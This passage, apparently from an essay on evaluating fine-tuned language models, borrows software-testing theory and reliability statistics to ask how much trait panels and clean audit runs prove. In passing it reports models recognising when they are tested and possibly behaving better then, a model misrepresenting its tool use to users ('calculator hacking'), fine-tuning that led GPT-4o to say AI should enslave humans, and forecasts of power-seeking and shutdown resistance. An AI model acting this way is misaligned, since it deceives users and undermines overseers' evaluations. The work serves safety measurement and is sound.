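The second number leaves out changes that don't affect how the program behaves. For example, a loop that counts up from 0 and stops at exactly 10 behaves the same if it stops at "10 or more". No program can always recognise these harmless mutants, and checking thousands by hand takes too long. Inozemtseva and Holmes assumed that any mutant the developers' full suite missed was harmless, which removed 35% of the mutants in one system. Some of those were probably real faults that the developers' tests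 missed. Studies of drug monitoring likewise leave out side effects that nobody found.

Here are five mutants of the averaging function, with what the two tests would return:

| Planted change | Test returns | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the highest score, not the lowest | 4 | 8 |
| Add the lowest score instead of subtracting it | 16 | 8 |
| Add 1 to the count instead of subtracting 1 | 2.7 | 8 |
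| Drop a score only when the user doesn't ask | 8 | 6 |
| Multiply by the count instead of dividing | 24 | 6 |

The tests catch all five changes, so the mutation score is 100%, but the crash is still there. None of the changes resembles forgetting to check whether there is only one score.

Mutation testing assumes that programmers write nearly correct programs, so that real faults are small. It also assumes that tests which catch simple faults will usually catch complicated ones too. Groce and colleagues call the evidence for both assumptions "interesting but not completely compelling".

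In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (2014), Just and colleagues tested the idea on 357 real faults. Suites that caught more mutants tended to catch more real faults, even after the researchers controlled for coverage. For 73% of the real faults, a test that exposed the fault also caught mutants that the earlier tests had missed. For the other 27%, the test caught no additional mutants, so a developer guided by those mutants would have had no reason to add it.

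Papadakis and colleagues (2018) drew random test suites for 231 real faults and found that mutation score correlated only weakly with catching the fault once they held suite size fixed. But this is the method that Chen and colleagues criticise. At 11 of the 20 suite sizes, most faults were either almost certain to be caught or almost certain to be missed.

Chen and colleagues found that test suites chosen to catch new mutants, or planted faults, did better than random ones. The best method they tried was to choose tests for coverage until no new code was left to run, and then choose tests for catching mutants. Planted faults are therefore a useful stand-in for most real faults, but a sizeable minority of real faults don't resemble any planted ones.

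### Grading a trait panel the same way

A developer could grade a trait panel by making 60 fine-tunes of a model, each with a known trait change, and running the panel on all of them. If the panel detects 45 of the 60 changes, it scores 75%. The developer should also run it on a few unchanged copies of the model, because a panel that always raised an alarm would score 100%.

The 75% score depends on which shifts the developer planted. Suppose 40 were in traits on the panel's list and 20 were in unlisted traits. The panel might catch 38 of the 40 listed shifts (95%) and 7 of the 20 unlisted ones (35%), the latter because a listed trait moved along with the unlisted one. If the developer had planted 20 listed shifts and 40 unlisted ones, the same panel would have scored about 55%. Nobody knows what mix ordinary fine-tuning produces, so it is unclear which score is closer to how the panel would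 do in practice.

The case for planted shifts is also weaker than the case for planted bugs. Planted bugs resemble mistakes that programmers make, such as typing a plus for a minus. There is no similar reason to think that accidental trait changes resemble the ones researchers plant, which are often strong and limited to one trait. Ye and colleagues found everyday-looking datasets that often had small effects on several behaviours at once.

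Some planted shifts will also fail to take hold, like the mutants that change nothing, and the developer should leave them out of the score. But if the developer uses the panel itself to decide which shifts took hold, every shift the panel missed will be left out and the score will be 100%. The developer needs a separate, more sensitive test to decide this, such as several hundred extra questions about the planted trait.

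A low score is still useful because it shows how far to trust the panel. If a panel misses half of the changes that someone made on purpose, there is little reason to trust it to catch accidental ones.

### Why passing tests can't prove a program correct

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra used an example from his own university to show why testing every possible input can be impractical. The university's new computer had a circuit for multiplying two 27-digit binary numbers. Testing all 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications (about 18 quadrillion), at a few tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years. Dijkstra concluded in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that testing can "show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence".

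That line follows from an argument about black boxes, devices we can judge only by their outputs, though people often quote it as a general dismissal of testing. Dijkstra's solution was to look inside. In *Concern for Correctness as a Guiding Principle for Program Composition*, an essay from the same year, he recommended building programs simple enough that a person could check a few cases and then infer from the program's structure that the rest must be right.

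The line also has exceptions. The newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that a programmer can sometimes try every input if a function accepts only a limited set.

Goodenough and Gerhart (1975), in *Toward a theory of test data selection*, worked out what it would take for a passing suite to prove a program correct. They started from the rule that a developer uses to decide whether a suite is thorough enough, such as "run every branch". Zhu, Hall and May (1997), in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, give the two properties that the rule would need:

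- A rule is reliable if all the suites that satisfy it agree: the program passes every one of them or fails every one.
- A rule is valid if, for any error in the program, at least one suite that satisfies the rule reveals it.

If a rule is both valid and reliable, one passing suite that satisfies it proves the program has no errors. If the program had an error, at least one suite satisfying the rule would fail, because the rule is valid. Every other suite satisfying it would then fail too, because the rule is reliable, and this contradicts the pass.

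For the averaging function, "run every branch" is valid, because a suite could satisfy it using a student with one score and find the crash. But it isn't reliable, because the suite with 4 and 8 also satisfies it and misses the crash. Goodenough and Gerhart gave "run every statement" and "run every path" as examples of unreliable rules. *Program Testing Complexity and Test Criteria* (1980) later showed that these rules fall well short of a guarantee even for very restricted kinds of program.

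In 1976 William Howden proved that no general procedure can find, for every program, a finite set of tests that settles whether the program is wrong. Such a set always exists, since a wrong program needs only one input that makes it fail. But the procedure would have to find the set without already knowing whether the program is wrong.

A result Alan Turing proved in 1936 helps show why no procedure can always find it. Turing proved that no program can correctly predict, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Take any program M and write a checker that, given a number n, runs M for n steps, then returns 1 if M has stopped and 0 if it hasn't. Suppose the checker is supposed to return 0 every time, which is correct only if M never stops. If Howden's procedure existed, it would supply a finite list of values of n to try. Running the checker on that list would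 reveal whether M ever stops, which Turing showed to be impossible in general.

This result need not hold if researchers limit the kinds of program they consider. Chow did so in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines* for systems that move between a fixed number of states, like a traffic light. *Finiteness and Bounds of Complete Test Point Sets for Program Verification* (1976) proved that a finite set of tests can show whether two programs behave identically if both belong to a known finite collection. The expected number of tests is at most the logarithm of the collection's size.

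Strictly speaking, Howden's proof doesn't apply to a language model either, because the maximum prompt length makes the number of possible prompts finite. But Dijkstra's objection still applies. If a model builds its text from 100,000 different pieces, there are 10⁵⁰ possible prompts of just ten pieces.

The result about finite collections doesn't help much either. A model with 9 billion weights, each stored in 16 bits, belongs to a finite collection, but the natural logarithm of that collection's size is around 100 billion. Those tests would also show only whether the fine-tuned model behaves exactly like the base model, and the developer already knows it doesn't.

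Reliability and validity help describe a trait panel's weakness. A panel with fixed questions is trivially reliable, apart from random noise, because only one suite satisfies the rule "ask these questions". But it isn't valid, because that suite won't reveal a shift that its questions don't bring out.

### What would coverage of a model count?

A computer can list every statement in a program, so an engineer can calculate the share that the tests ran and see which ones they missed. There is no complete list of a model's traits. Hunter and colleagues scored 24 traits, and Anthropic scored 42 dimensions in its audit of Opus 4.8. Each covered 100% of its own list, but that percentage can't show how many traits the list left out.

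Measuring code coverage doesn't work for models either. The program that runs a language model is fairly short and does nearly the same calculations for every prompt, so the prompt "hello" would run most of its lines. The differences in behaviour come from the weights.

Researchers therefore tried counting neurons, the units inside a network that respond with varying strength to each input. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons that at least one test input activates above a set level. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada and colleagues adjusted methods for generating test inputs so that the inputs would activate more neurons. The resulting tests found fewer failures, looked less natural and pushed the networks towards a narrower set of answers.

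Coverage may have a more modest use in language models, which is to help testers find prompts unlike those already on a panel. Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, found that prompts designed to get around a model's safety training activate different patterns of neurons than ordinary prompts do. But an active neuron doesn't show whether the answer was good, just as running a line of code doesn't show whether it contains a bug.

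### Which tests could a change affect?

Running thousands of tests after every edit can be slow, so engineers often run only some of them, a practice called regression-test selection. The selection is safe if it includes every test whose result the edit could change. To find those tests, a tool records which parts of the program each test uses. If a programmer edits only the averaging function, tests that never call it can't give a different result, as long as nothing else has changed.

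Fine-tuning offers no such shortcut. Low-rank adaptation, a popular method that takes little compute, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on, usually less than 1% of the model's size, but every answer passes through that add-on. Comparing the weights before and after shows which numbers changed, but not whether the model has become more flattering. Researchers can partly interpret what happens inside a model, but not well enough to rule out a change in a trait, so the only safe selection is to run every test.

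The training data gives a rough hint of how much a model might change. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama model on harmless questions with human-written answers, and it became much more willing to comply with harmful requests. Training it on the same questions with its own answers increased that willingness far less. So the unfamiliar content caused most of the damage, not fine-tuning itself. A developer could expect a smaller shift from data that resembles what the model already writes, but still wouldn't know which traits to leave out of the tests.

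### Who decides whether an answer is right?

In software testing, an oracle is whatever determines whether a test's output is right. An oracle for crashes is trivial, because anybody can see that a program has crashed, but other oracles can be very hard to build. Groce and colleagues give the example of a file system, where the easiest way to check the results is to compare them with those of another file system that already works.

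The oracle for trait tests is usually a judge model, which can be accurate on the kind of answer it was trained on. Fraser and colleagues used a judge trained on 2,640 hand-labelled answers. Its agreement with human labels, corrected for chance, was 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement.

But fine-tuning can produce answers unlike anything the judge has seen. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained models on multiple-choice science questions, where the right answer is a single letter. One Qwen model's measured rate of harmful answers then rose from 27% to 49%. The researchers read the output of such models and found that some had started to answer safety questions with single letters too, many of which the judge had labelled unsafe. The model had changed, and a developer would want to know about it, but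 it hadn't become dangerous in the way the score suggested.

The choice of questions can even reverse the result. After training on school maths problems, a Llama model gave fewer harmful answers than the original model on one set of harmful requests and more on another. The same judge scored both sets, and a developer could truthfully report either result. The rule "test it on harmful requests" is therefore not reliable in Goodenough and Gerhart's sense.

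### Scores that move on their own

Even in ordinary software, some tests pass on one run and fail on the next, perhaps because they depend on the time or on which of two tasks finishes first. Kochhar and colleagues therefore ran their tests 50 times on the unchanged program and threw out any that gave inconsistent results.

Doing that with a language model would throw out most of a panel, because the model's answers vary from run to run, so developers average over many answers instead. In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024) argue that regression testing needs fundamental changes for language models. Their reasons include this randomness and the fact that small changes in a prompt's wording can alter the result.

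Training also adds randomness. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned each of their models five times with the same data and settings, changing only the random seed, a starting number that determines chance details of the training. In the most extreme case, one version of a Llama model complied with 73% of harmful requests and another with 82%. All the versions were substantially more compliant than the base model, but the size of the increase varied with the seed.

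So a developer can't certify a fine-tuning recipe by testing one model made with it. If the hospital's supplier retrains a medical model on the same data with a new seed, the result is a different model that needs its own tests.

### Tests that wear out

A regression suite becomes less likely to find new bugs as developers fix the ones it catches, because the remaining bugs are the ones it misses. In a 1990 textbook, Boris Beizer called this the pesticide paradox, after insects that survive spraying because they are resistant.

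Trait panels can lose their usefulness faster, because developers often use the scores to choose between models. Suppose a developer makes ten fine-tunes, each truly 5 points more flattering than the original model, and the panel's measurements are typically off by about 3 points in either direction. If the developer releases the version with the lowest flattery score, its measured shift will average only about 0.4 points. The released model is as flattering as the other nine, but selection alone makes it appear to have hardly changed.

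Training a model to do well on the panel's questions makes this worse, since the model can learn to answer them well without changing how it behaves elsewhere. OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when it trained GPT-4o on users' approval and then used their approval to check the result.

The remedy is to test the chosen model again on new questions about the same traits. In the example, its measured shift would then return to about 5 points on average. The old questions can still reveal whether a known problem has returned, but the score on a certificate should come from questions that were not used to train or choose the model.

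## How much does a clean test run prove?

Suppose a developer picks a fine-tune, tests it on fresh questions and finds nothing wrong. It could still have a problem too rare to have turned up. The more tests the developer runs, the rarer that problem would have to be.

### The rule of three

If a behaviour appears in a fraction p of conversations, the chance that one conversation is free of it is 1 − p. The chance that n independent conversations are all free of it is

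chance of a clean run = (1 − p)ⁿ

The higher the rate p, the less likely a clean run becomes. By convention, statisticians look for the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a run of n tests finds no failures, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the true failure rate at 3 ÷ n. If the rate were higher than that, fewer than one run in twenty would be clean. The true rate may be far lower, or zero.

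The audit of Claude Opus 4.8 had about 2,600 sessions. If some behaviour appeared in none of them, the upper bound on its rate would be 3 ÷ 2,600, or about 0.12%. At that rate, a service with 10 million conversations a day could still produce about 11,500 cases a day.

| Clean conversations | 95% upper bound on the rate | Cases a day at that rate, in 10 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | 150,000 |
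| 2,600 | 0.12% | 11,500 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

A judge that misses harmful answers weakens the bound. The judge model that Kaplan checked recognised 77% of them. With that judge, 2,600 clean sessions provide only as much evidence as about 2,000 would with a perfect judge, and the bound rises to 0.15%.

By the same formula, a developer needs about 300,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing a 1-in-100,000 behaviour at least once. With only 100,000, the developer would have a 37% chance of missing it.

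### Why the bound doesn't carry over to real use

The rule of three assumes that the test conversations are independent and come from the same mix as real ones, but the audit's sessions meet neither condition.

Anthropic ran each of its roughly 1,300 scenarios twice. If a behaviour depends entirely on the scenario, the second session adds nothing, and the bound is 3 ÷ 1,300, or 0.23%. The problem is much worse for small panels. If a panel has 20 questions, each asked ten times, and the behaviour depends on the question, the panel tests only 20 cases, and up to 14% of similar questions could still trigger the behaviour. Counting all 200 answers as separate tests would give a bound of 1.5%, which is far too low.

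The mix of conversations is a bigger problem, because running more sessions doesn't fix it. Suppose a fine-tuned model gives reckless advice whenever someone asks about tax in Portuguese, and 1% of real conversations are about that. If no scenario covers it, the developer could run a million clean sessions and calculate an upper bound of 0.0003%, when the true rate is 1%. An audit can also overestimate a rate, because many of its scenarios are designed to provoke bad behaviour. A behaviour that shows up in 1% of its sessions may be much rarer among ordinary users.

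Models can also often tell tests from real use. The UK government's AI Security Institute asked an early version of Opus 4.8 to distinguish real deployment data from synthetic copies of the same tasks. The model was right 79% of the time, compared with 68% for Opus 4.7. In one of the institute's tests, it raised the possibility that it was being tested, without prompting, in 26% of runs.

In the worst case, a model would behave perfectly in every test it recognised. If it recognised 79% of its tests, only about 550 of 2,600 clean sessions would count as evidence, and the bound would rise from 0.12% to about 0.55%. That is probably too pessimistic for Opus 4.8, whose behaviour changed only modestly when Anthropic suppressed the internal signs of test awareness. Drug testers don't have to make this allowance, because a drug can't detect whether the person taking it is in a trial.

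### Replaying real conversations

The obvious remedy is to test on real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The company takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying details, cuts each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and has the new model write the next reply. A judge model then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of tools. After release, the company runs the same checks on real traffic to see how well the earlier results predicted the model's behaviour.

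OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or as 7. When a behaviour's rate changed by at least half, the simulation usually predicted the direction of the change. On the behaviours for which OpenAI could compare the simulation with its older tests, which use prompts that earlier models had handled badly, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the older tests 54%.

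Replaying also makes tests harder to recognise. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, about the same as the 5.4% of real conversations it misclassified as tests. It correctly classified nearly all of the traditional tests.

The forecasts were less impressive for behaviours that hardly changed. For GPT-5.4, assuming that every rate would stay the same was about as accurate overall as the simulation. But a developer looking for untargeted shifts cares most about the rates that do change. Among the 11 rates that changed by at least half, the simulation was closer to the true rate than the no-change assumption for eight.

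In one forecast, Williams and colleagues badly underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would engage in "calculator hacking", which means using a web browsing tool as a calculator while presenting this to the user as a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the error came from differences between the simulated tools and the real ones, so a larger sample would have made the estimate more precise but still wrong. A bound from the rule of three would have had the same flaw, since it accounts only for sampling error.

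OpenAI also doesn't expect the simulation to measure anything rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. It covers only one reply per conversation, and the study left out business customers, programming agents and conversations with attached files.

A hospital could use the method on its own records only if it has already run a chatbot. As a substitute for private records, OpenAI tried about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection. The forecasts were accurate enough to be useful, though they were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. However, WildChat users aren't hospital patients, and a specialised fine-tune may get questions that are rare in any public collection.

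### When one failure in a billion is too many

A bound of 1 in 100,000 would be more than enough for flattery, but it might not be enough for helping somebody make a biological weapon. Engineers who build aircraft controls have faced such strict requirements for decades, and two papers from 1993 explain why testing alone can't show that a system meets them.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a flight computer that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. That is about one failure in 10 billion hours. To see a single failure, engineers would have to run one computer for more than a million years, or 10,000 computers for 114 years, and one failure would still be too few for a reliable estimate of the failure rate.

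Fixing bugs along the way doesn't help enough. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, used data from an experiment in which removing bugs cut one program's chance of failing on an input from 98% to 0.08%. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

The calculation has an exception for systems that can be tested much faster than they are used. A system that handles one input a month, but takes a tenth of a second to test, needs only 16 days of testing. Language models are similar in that a developer can run thousands of copies at once without waiting for real users. If each conversation cost one cent to generate and judge, 300,000 of them would cost $3,000. Showing that a behaviour is rarer than one in a billion would take 3 billion clean conversations and cost $30 million, which is expensive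 but possible.

Even a large number of tests can mislead, though. In *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) point out that fast computers had made very long test runs feasible for some software, so engineers had to worry more about whether the test setup was realistic and whether the program that checked the answers was right. After 3 billion test conversations, a developer would have far more reason to doubt the judge model than the sample size.

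The other 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asks what an engineer should expect after a long run without failures. Their method is Bayesian, like DuMouchel's for side-effect reports, so the answer depends on the starting guess. For someone who starts with no idea of the failure rate, it is

chance of no failure in the next t hours = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

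where t₀ is the number of failure-free hours so far. After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%.

The same reasoning applies to conversations. Even if 2,600 clean sessions were a fair sample of real use, there would be only a 50% chance that the next 2,600 would also be clean. The chance that all 10 million conversations in a day would be clean would be about 1 in 3,800.

The best reply to the pessimists is that engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. They may know that the design is simple, that a careful team built it, or that earlier versions ran for years without trouble. Littlewood and Strigini accept that this evidence justifies some confidence, but they calculate that it usually can't justify enough. If an engineer tests a system for 1,000 hours and wants to claim that it will probably run for a million, nearly all of the confidence has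 to come from what the engineer believed before the test.

A good record doesn't justify that much confidence either. If a team's method has succeeded n times out of n, and we know nothing else about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). Ten successes give 92%, and 98 successes give 99%, which is still far below the confidence an aircraft regulator wants. Even these figures assume that the new project is just like the old ones.

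A developer has some evidence of this kind about a fine-tune. The base model may have behaved well for months, the company may have made twenty similar fine-tunes, and somebody may have read the training data. But a small change in training can cause a large change in behaviour. Fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code was enough to make GPT-4o say that AI should enslave humans. The developer's evidence is therefore weaker than it would be in other kinds of engineering, where a small change to a proven design is usually safe. A developer who finds a problem and retrains also loses some of the earlier evidence, because the fix can introduce a new fault.

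Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2011 that the level of reliability anyone can prove depends on the system, the money available for testing and what engineers know about similar systems. They were responding to people who sometimes cite the 1993 papers as setting a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. Where the evidence falls short of the requirement, they would rather have society openly accept a higher risk, or not use the system, than pretend that good practice has closed the gap.

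### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents ways to estimate rare behaviour without waiting for it to happen. A prompt can be risky even if the model answers it safely the first time, because a single test will almost certainly miss a harmful answer that the model gives once in 10,000 tries. The paper measures the probability of a harmful answer by sampling many answers, or by calculating how likely the model is to produce a particular harmful sentence.

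They then look at the riskiest prompts. In a larger set of prompts, the worst one will usually be worse, and the researchers found that this growth follows a regular pattern. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the logarithm of the worst probability by roughly the same factor. Here is an invented example in which that factor is two-thirds:

| Number of prompts | Chance of a harmful answer to the worst prompt | Source of the figure |
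|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 60 | Forecast |

A developer who tried each of the first 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly see nothing wrong. But the forecast is that 100,000 prompts would probably include one that a persistent user could exploit within an hour. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit a line through the ten riskiest prompts instead of using two points.

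They tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. Using 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. That is a wide margin, but the alternative is often no estimate at all. Across all their settings for this task, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts. The simpler method is worse for safety because forecasts that are too low give false reassurance.

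They also tried 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as telling the model to act as a health assistant, and forecast how likely the worst of them was to make the model seek power or resist shutdown. This is closer to an untargeted shift, and the forecasts were again fairly accurate, though the model only answered multiple-choice questions.

The forecasts reach at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test set, and they assume that future prompts will come from the same mix as the test prompts. They also depend heavily on which ten prompts happen to be the riskiest. More fundamentally, testers can only measure the probability of a behaviour they have already decided to look for.

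Another approach is to make the rare behaviour common and then correct for having done so. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, a paper from April 2026, does this for a single prompt with a technique called importance sampling. The researchers adjust the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, collect answers from it, and give each answer a weight:

weight = probability of the answer from the original model ÷ probability from the unsafe version

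Suppose the unsafe version gives harmful answers 20% of the time, and those answers have an average weight of 1 in 20,000. The original model's rate is then about 0.2 ÷ 20,000, or 1 in 100,000. A thousand answers from the unsafe version would include about 200 harmful ones, whereas sampling the original model directly would take 300,000 answers to be reasonably sure of seeing one. The estimate becomes unreliable if a few answers have very large weights, which happens when the unsafe version differs too much from the original.

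*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the frequency of rare behaviour in stages, without access to the model's internals. Suppose the behaviour is writing absurdly long answers, and 10% of prompts lead to answers of over 1,000 words. Among variations on those prompts, 10% lead to over 3,000 words. Among variations on the prompts that passed 3,000, 30% lead to over 8,000. Multiplying the three percentages gives the share of all prompts that lead to more than 8,000 words, 0.3%.

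Eshra and colleagues used as few as 200 test prompts to estimate the rates of severe cases in models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But a computer generated the prompts from random numbers, and they warn against reading the results as rates in real use. The results are better for comparing two models, such as a fine-tune and its base model, on the same artificial mix of prompts. So far the method has covered only overlong and repetitive answers, which a computer can score without a judge.

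### Testing sixty traits at once

A test run can also flag shifts that didn't happen, and this becomes more likely as the developer tests more traits. Suppose a developer tests 60 traits at the usual 5% level and none has changed. On average, three tests will give false alarms. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. False alarms on related traits tend to occur together, which lowers that chance but leaves the average at three.

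Anthropic showed a 95% margin of error for each dimension of its audit. Two identical models compared on all 42 dimensions at the 5% significance level would seem to differ on about two dimensions by chance.

The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 60 traits, a result counts only if its p-value is below 0.0008. (The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the trait hasn't changed.) This keeps the chance of any false alarm in the whole panel to at most 5%, but it misses many real shifts.

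False-discovery-rate control is less strict. It allows some false alarms but limits their share among the traits that the developer flags. The usual procedure, which Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995, works like this:

1. Sort the traits by p-value, smallest first.
2. Give each trait a limit equal to its rank × 0.05 ÷ the number of traits.
3. Find the last trait on the list whose p-value is within its limit.
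4. Flag that trait and every trait above it.

Here are the first six results from an invented panel of 60:

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Within its limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0008 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.0017 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.0011 | 0.0025 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.0036 | 0.0033 | No |
| 5 | 0.0040 | 0.0042 | Yes |
| 6 | 0.0090 | 0.0050 | No |

If every later trait's p-value is also over its limit, the developer flags the first five traits. The fourth is flagged even though it is over its own limit, because the fifth is within its limit. With a Bonferroni correction, the developer would flag only the first two. If four more traits had p-values between 0.01 and 0.05, a developer who made no correction would flag ten.

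Over many panels, no more than about 5% of the flagged traits will be false alarms on average, provided the tests are independent or tend to err in the same direction. The procedure works best when fine-tuning moves many traits at once. When only one trait has shifted, it is almost as strict as Bonferroni, and a wider panel then makes that shift harder to find. This table assumes a shift three times as large as its standard error, the typical random error in measuring it:

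| Traits on the panel | Chance of detecting the one real shift | Answers needed per trait to restore the chance to 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | Same as before |
| 10 | 58% | 1.6 times as many |
| 60 | 37% | 2.1 times as many |
| 600 | 17% | 2.7 times as many |

The number of answers needed per trait grows slowly as traits are added, but the total rises quickly. Testing 600 traits takes about 1,600 times as many answers as testing one.

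Another option is to test every trait at the 5% level and then retest only the flagged ones on new questions. In a panel of 60 traits, the first round would produce about three false alarms, and an average of 0.15 would remain after the retest. The real shift in the table would be flagged in both rounds 72% of the time, nearly twice as often as under the strict correction. Drug analysts who scan thousands of diagnoses with the tree-based method face the same trade-off between false alarms and missed effects, but they can't get data on new patients as quickly as model testers can get answers to new questions.

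Certification makes the developer worry more about rejecting a harmless fine-tune, because a single failed trait blocks the certificate. If a harmless fine-tune has a 95% chance of passing on each of 60 independent traits, it has only about a 5% chance of passing on all of them. Raising that overall chance to 90% would require a 99.8% chance on each trait, which means collecting many more answers or setting looser limits. Developers will always be somewhat tempted to loosen the limits or shorten the list of traits.

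### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

These calculations concern behaviours that somebody has named. Alan Turing and I. J. Good, drawing on their codebreaking work in the Second World War, developed a way to estimate how much remains unseen.

Suppose reviewers read 2,000 transcripts, write down every distinct behaviour they notice, and find that 40 behaviours appeared exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next transcript shows a new behaviour is

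behaviours seen exactly once ÷ number of transcripts = 40 ÷ 2,000 = 2%

To see why, suppose you set aside one of the 2,000 transcripts at random and read the other 1,999 first. The last transcript would show you something new only if it contained a behaviour that appeared in none of the others. At most 40 of the 2,000 transcripts contain such a behaviour, so the chance of this is at most 2%. The next real transcript should have about the same chance of showing something new.

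In *Assurance in Software Testing*, Böhme (2018) applied this idea to software. He had met a company whose main product was a fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program many generated inputs to find security holes. Inspectors could use it to certify medical devices, but the certification rules didn't specify how long to run it. When it found nothing, the inspector decided from experience when to stop.

Böhme treated testing as ecologists treat a survey of insects in a rainforest. Each input is like a captured insect, and the program's behavior on that input, such as the path it takes through the code, is like the insect's species. A fuzzer may find no security holes but still find thousands of paths, many of them only once. Since a hole would count as a new species, the chance that the next input reveals one can't be higher than the chance that it reveals any new species. The Good-Turing estimate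 therefore gives an upper limit on the risk, even if testing has found no failures.

Ecologists can also estimate how many species they have missed. If 16 behaviours in the invented example appeared exactly twice, alongside the 40 that appeared once, a standard formula gives 40² ÷ (2 × 16), or at least about 50 unseen behaviours. Reading another 2,000 transcripts should reveal about 28 of them, and the chance of finding a new behaviour in the next transcript would then fall to about 0.9%. A developer could use these figures to decide whether more reading is worthwhile.

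*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) tested such estimates by running a popular fuzzer on six programs for about eight months of computer time in total. The estimates were reasonably accurate, but one was much too low. Ten minutes into testing an image program, the fuzzer had covered 70.5% of the code, and the formula predicted that coverage would be 71.7% after five more minutes. It was 83.3%, because the fuzzer had used its earlier discoveries to reach a new part of the program.

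The estimate assumes that the chance of finding each species stays about the same throughout. An investigator model that changes its approach after finding something interesting breaks this assumption, much as the fuzzer did. The estimate also covers only the inputs that the tester can produce. A tester who has only English transcripts can't use them to estimate how many surprises there are in Portuguese.

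Deciding what counts as a new kind is harder for behaviour than for insects. According to *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023), these methods don't work for security holes, partly because the samples aren't independent and partly because it is often unclear whether two crashes have the same cause. Telling kinds apart is even harder with traits. If one reviewer records flattery about poems and flattery about business plans as separate behaviours, and another records both as flattery, they will get different counts. Counting ten behaviours seen twice as twenty seen once would raise the number seen once from 40 to 60, and the estimate from 2% to 3%.

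The estimate also doesn't distinguish harmless surprises from dangerous ones. Most of that 2% might be harmless oddities, such as telling people to go to bed, and a dangerous behaviour could be a thousand times rarer. Böhme adds that any guarantee covers only faults the tester can recognise. If a model subtly slants its medical advice and no reviewer notices, the slanted transcripts will be counted as ordinary and make the estimate look better.

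A trait panel can't provide the numbers for this calculation because it never records new kinds of behaviour. Someone has to read the transcripts without a list of traits to look for and describe the behaviour they find.

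## Can an open-ended search find the shifts that a fixed list misses?

A developer can search for shifts without a list of traits by giving the base model and the fine-tune the same prompts, looking for any consistent difference between the answers, and then naming it. Software engineers have compared programs this way for decades and call it differential testing.

### Two programs, one input

*Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes how engineers at the computer maker Digital tested compilers, which translate a programmer's code into machine instructions. The engineers automatically generated random C programs and gave each one to several compilers. If one compiler's result differed from the others, they had found a possible bug. Nobody had to work out the right result in advance, which made it practical to run millions of tests.

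This turned up bugs that few people would have thought to list. One compiler crashed on the number 1E1000 (a 1 followed by a thousand zeros), and another couldn't read a number with too many zeros in front of it. Generating useful inputs took a lot of work, though. Random characters tested little beyond the compilers' error messages, so the team built C's vocabulary into the generator, then its grammar, then its rules for combining different kinds of number. With each addition, the tests reached deeper parts of the compilers.

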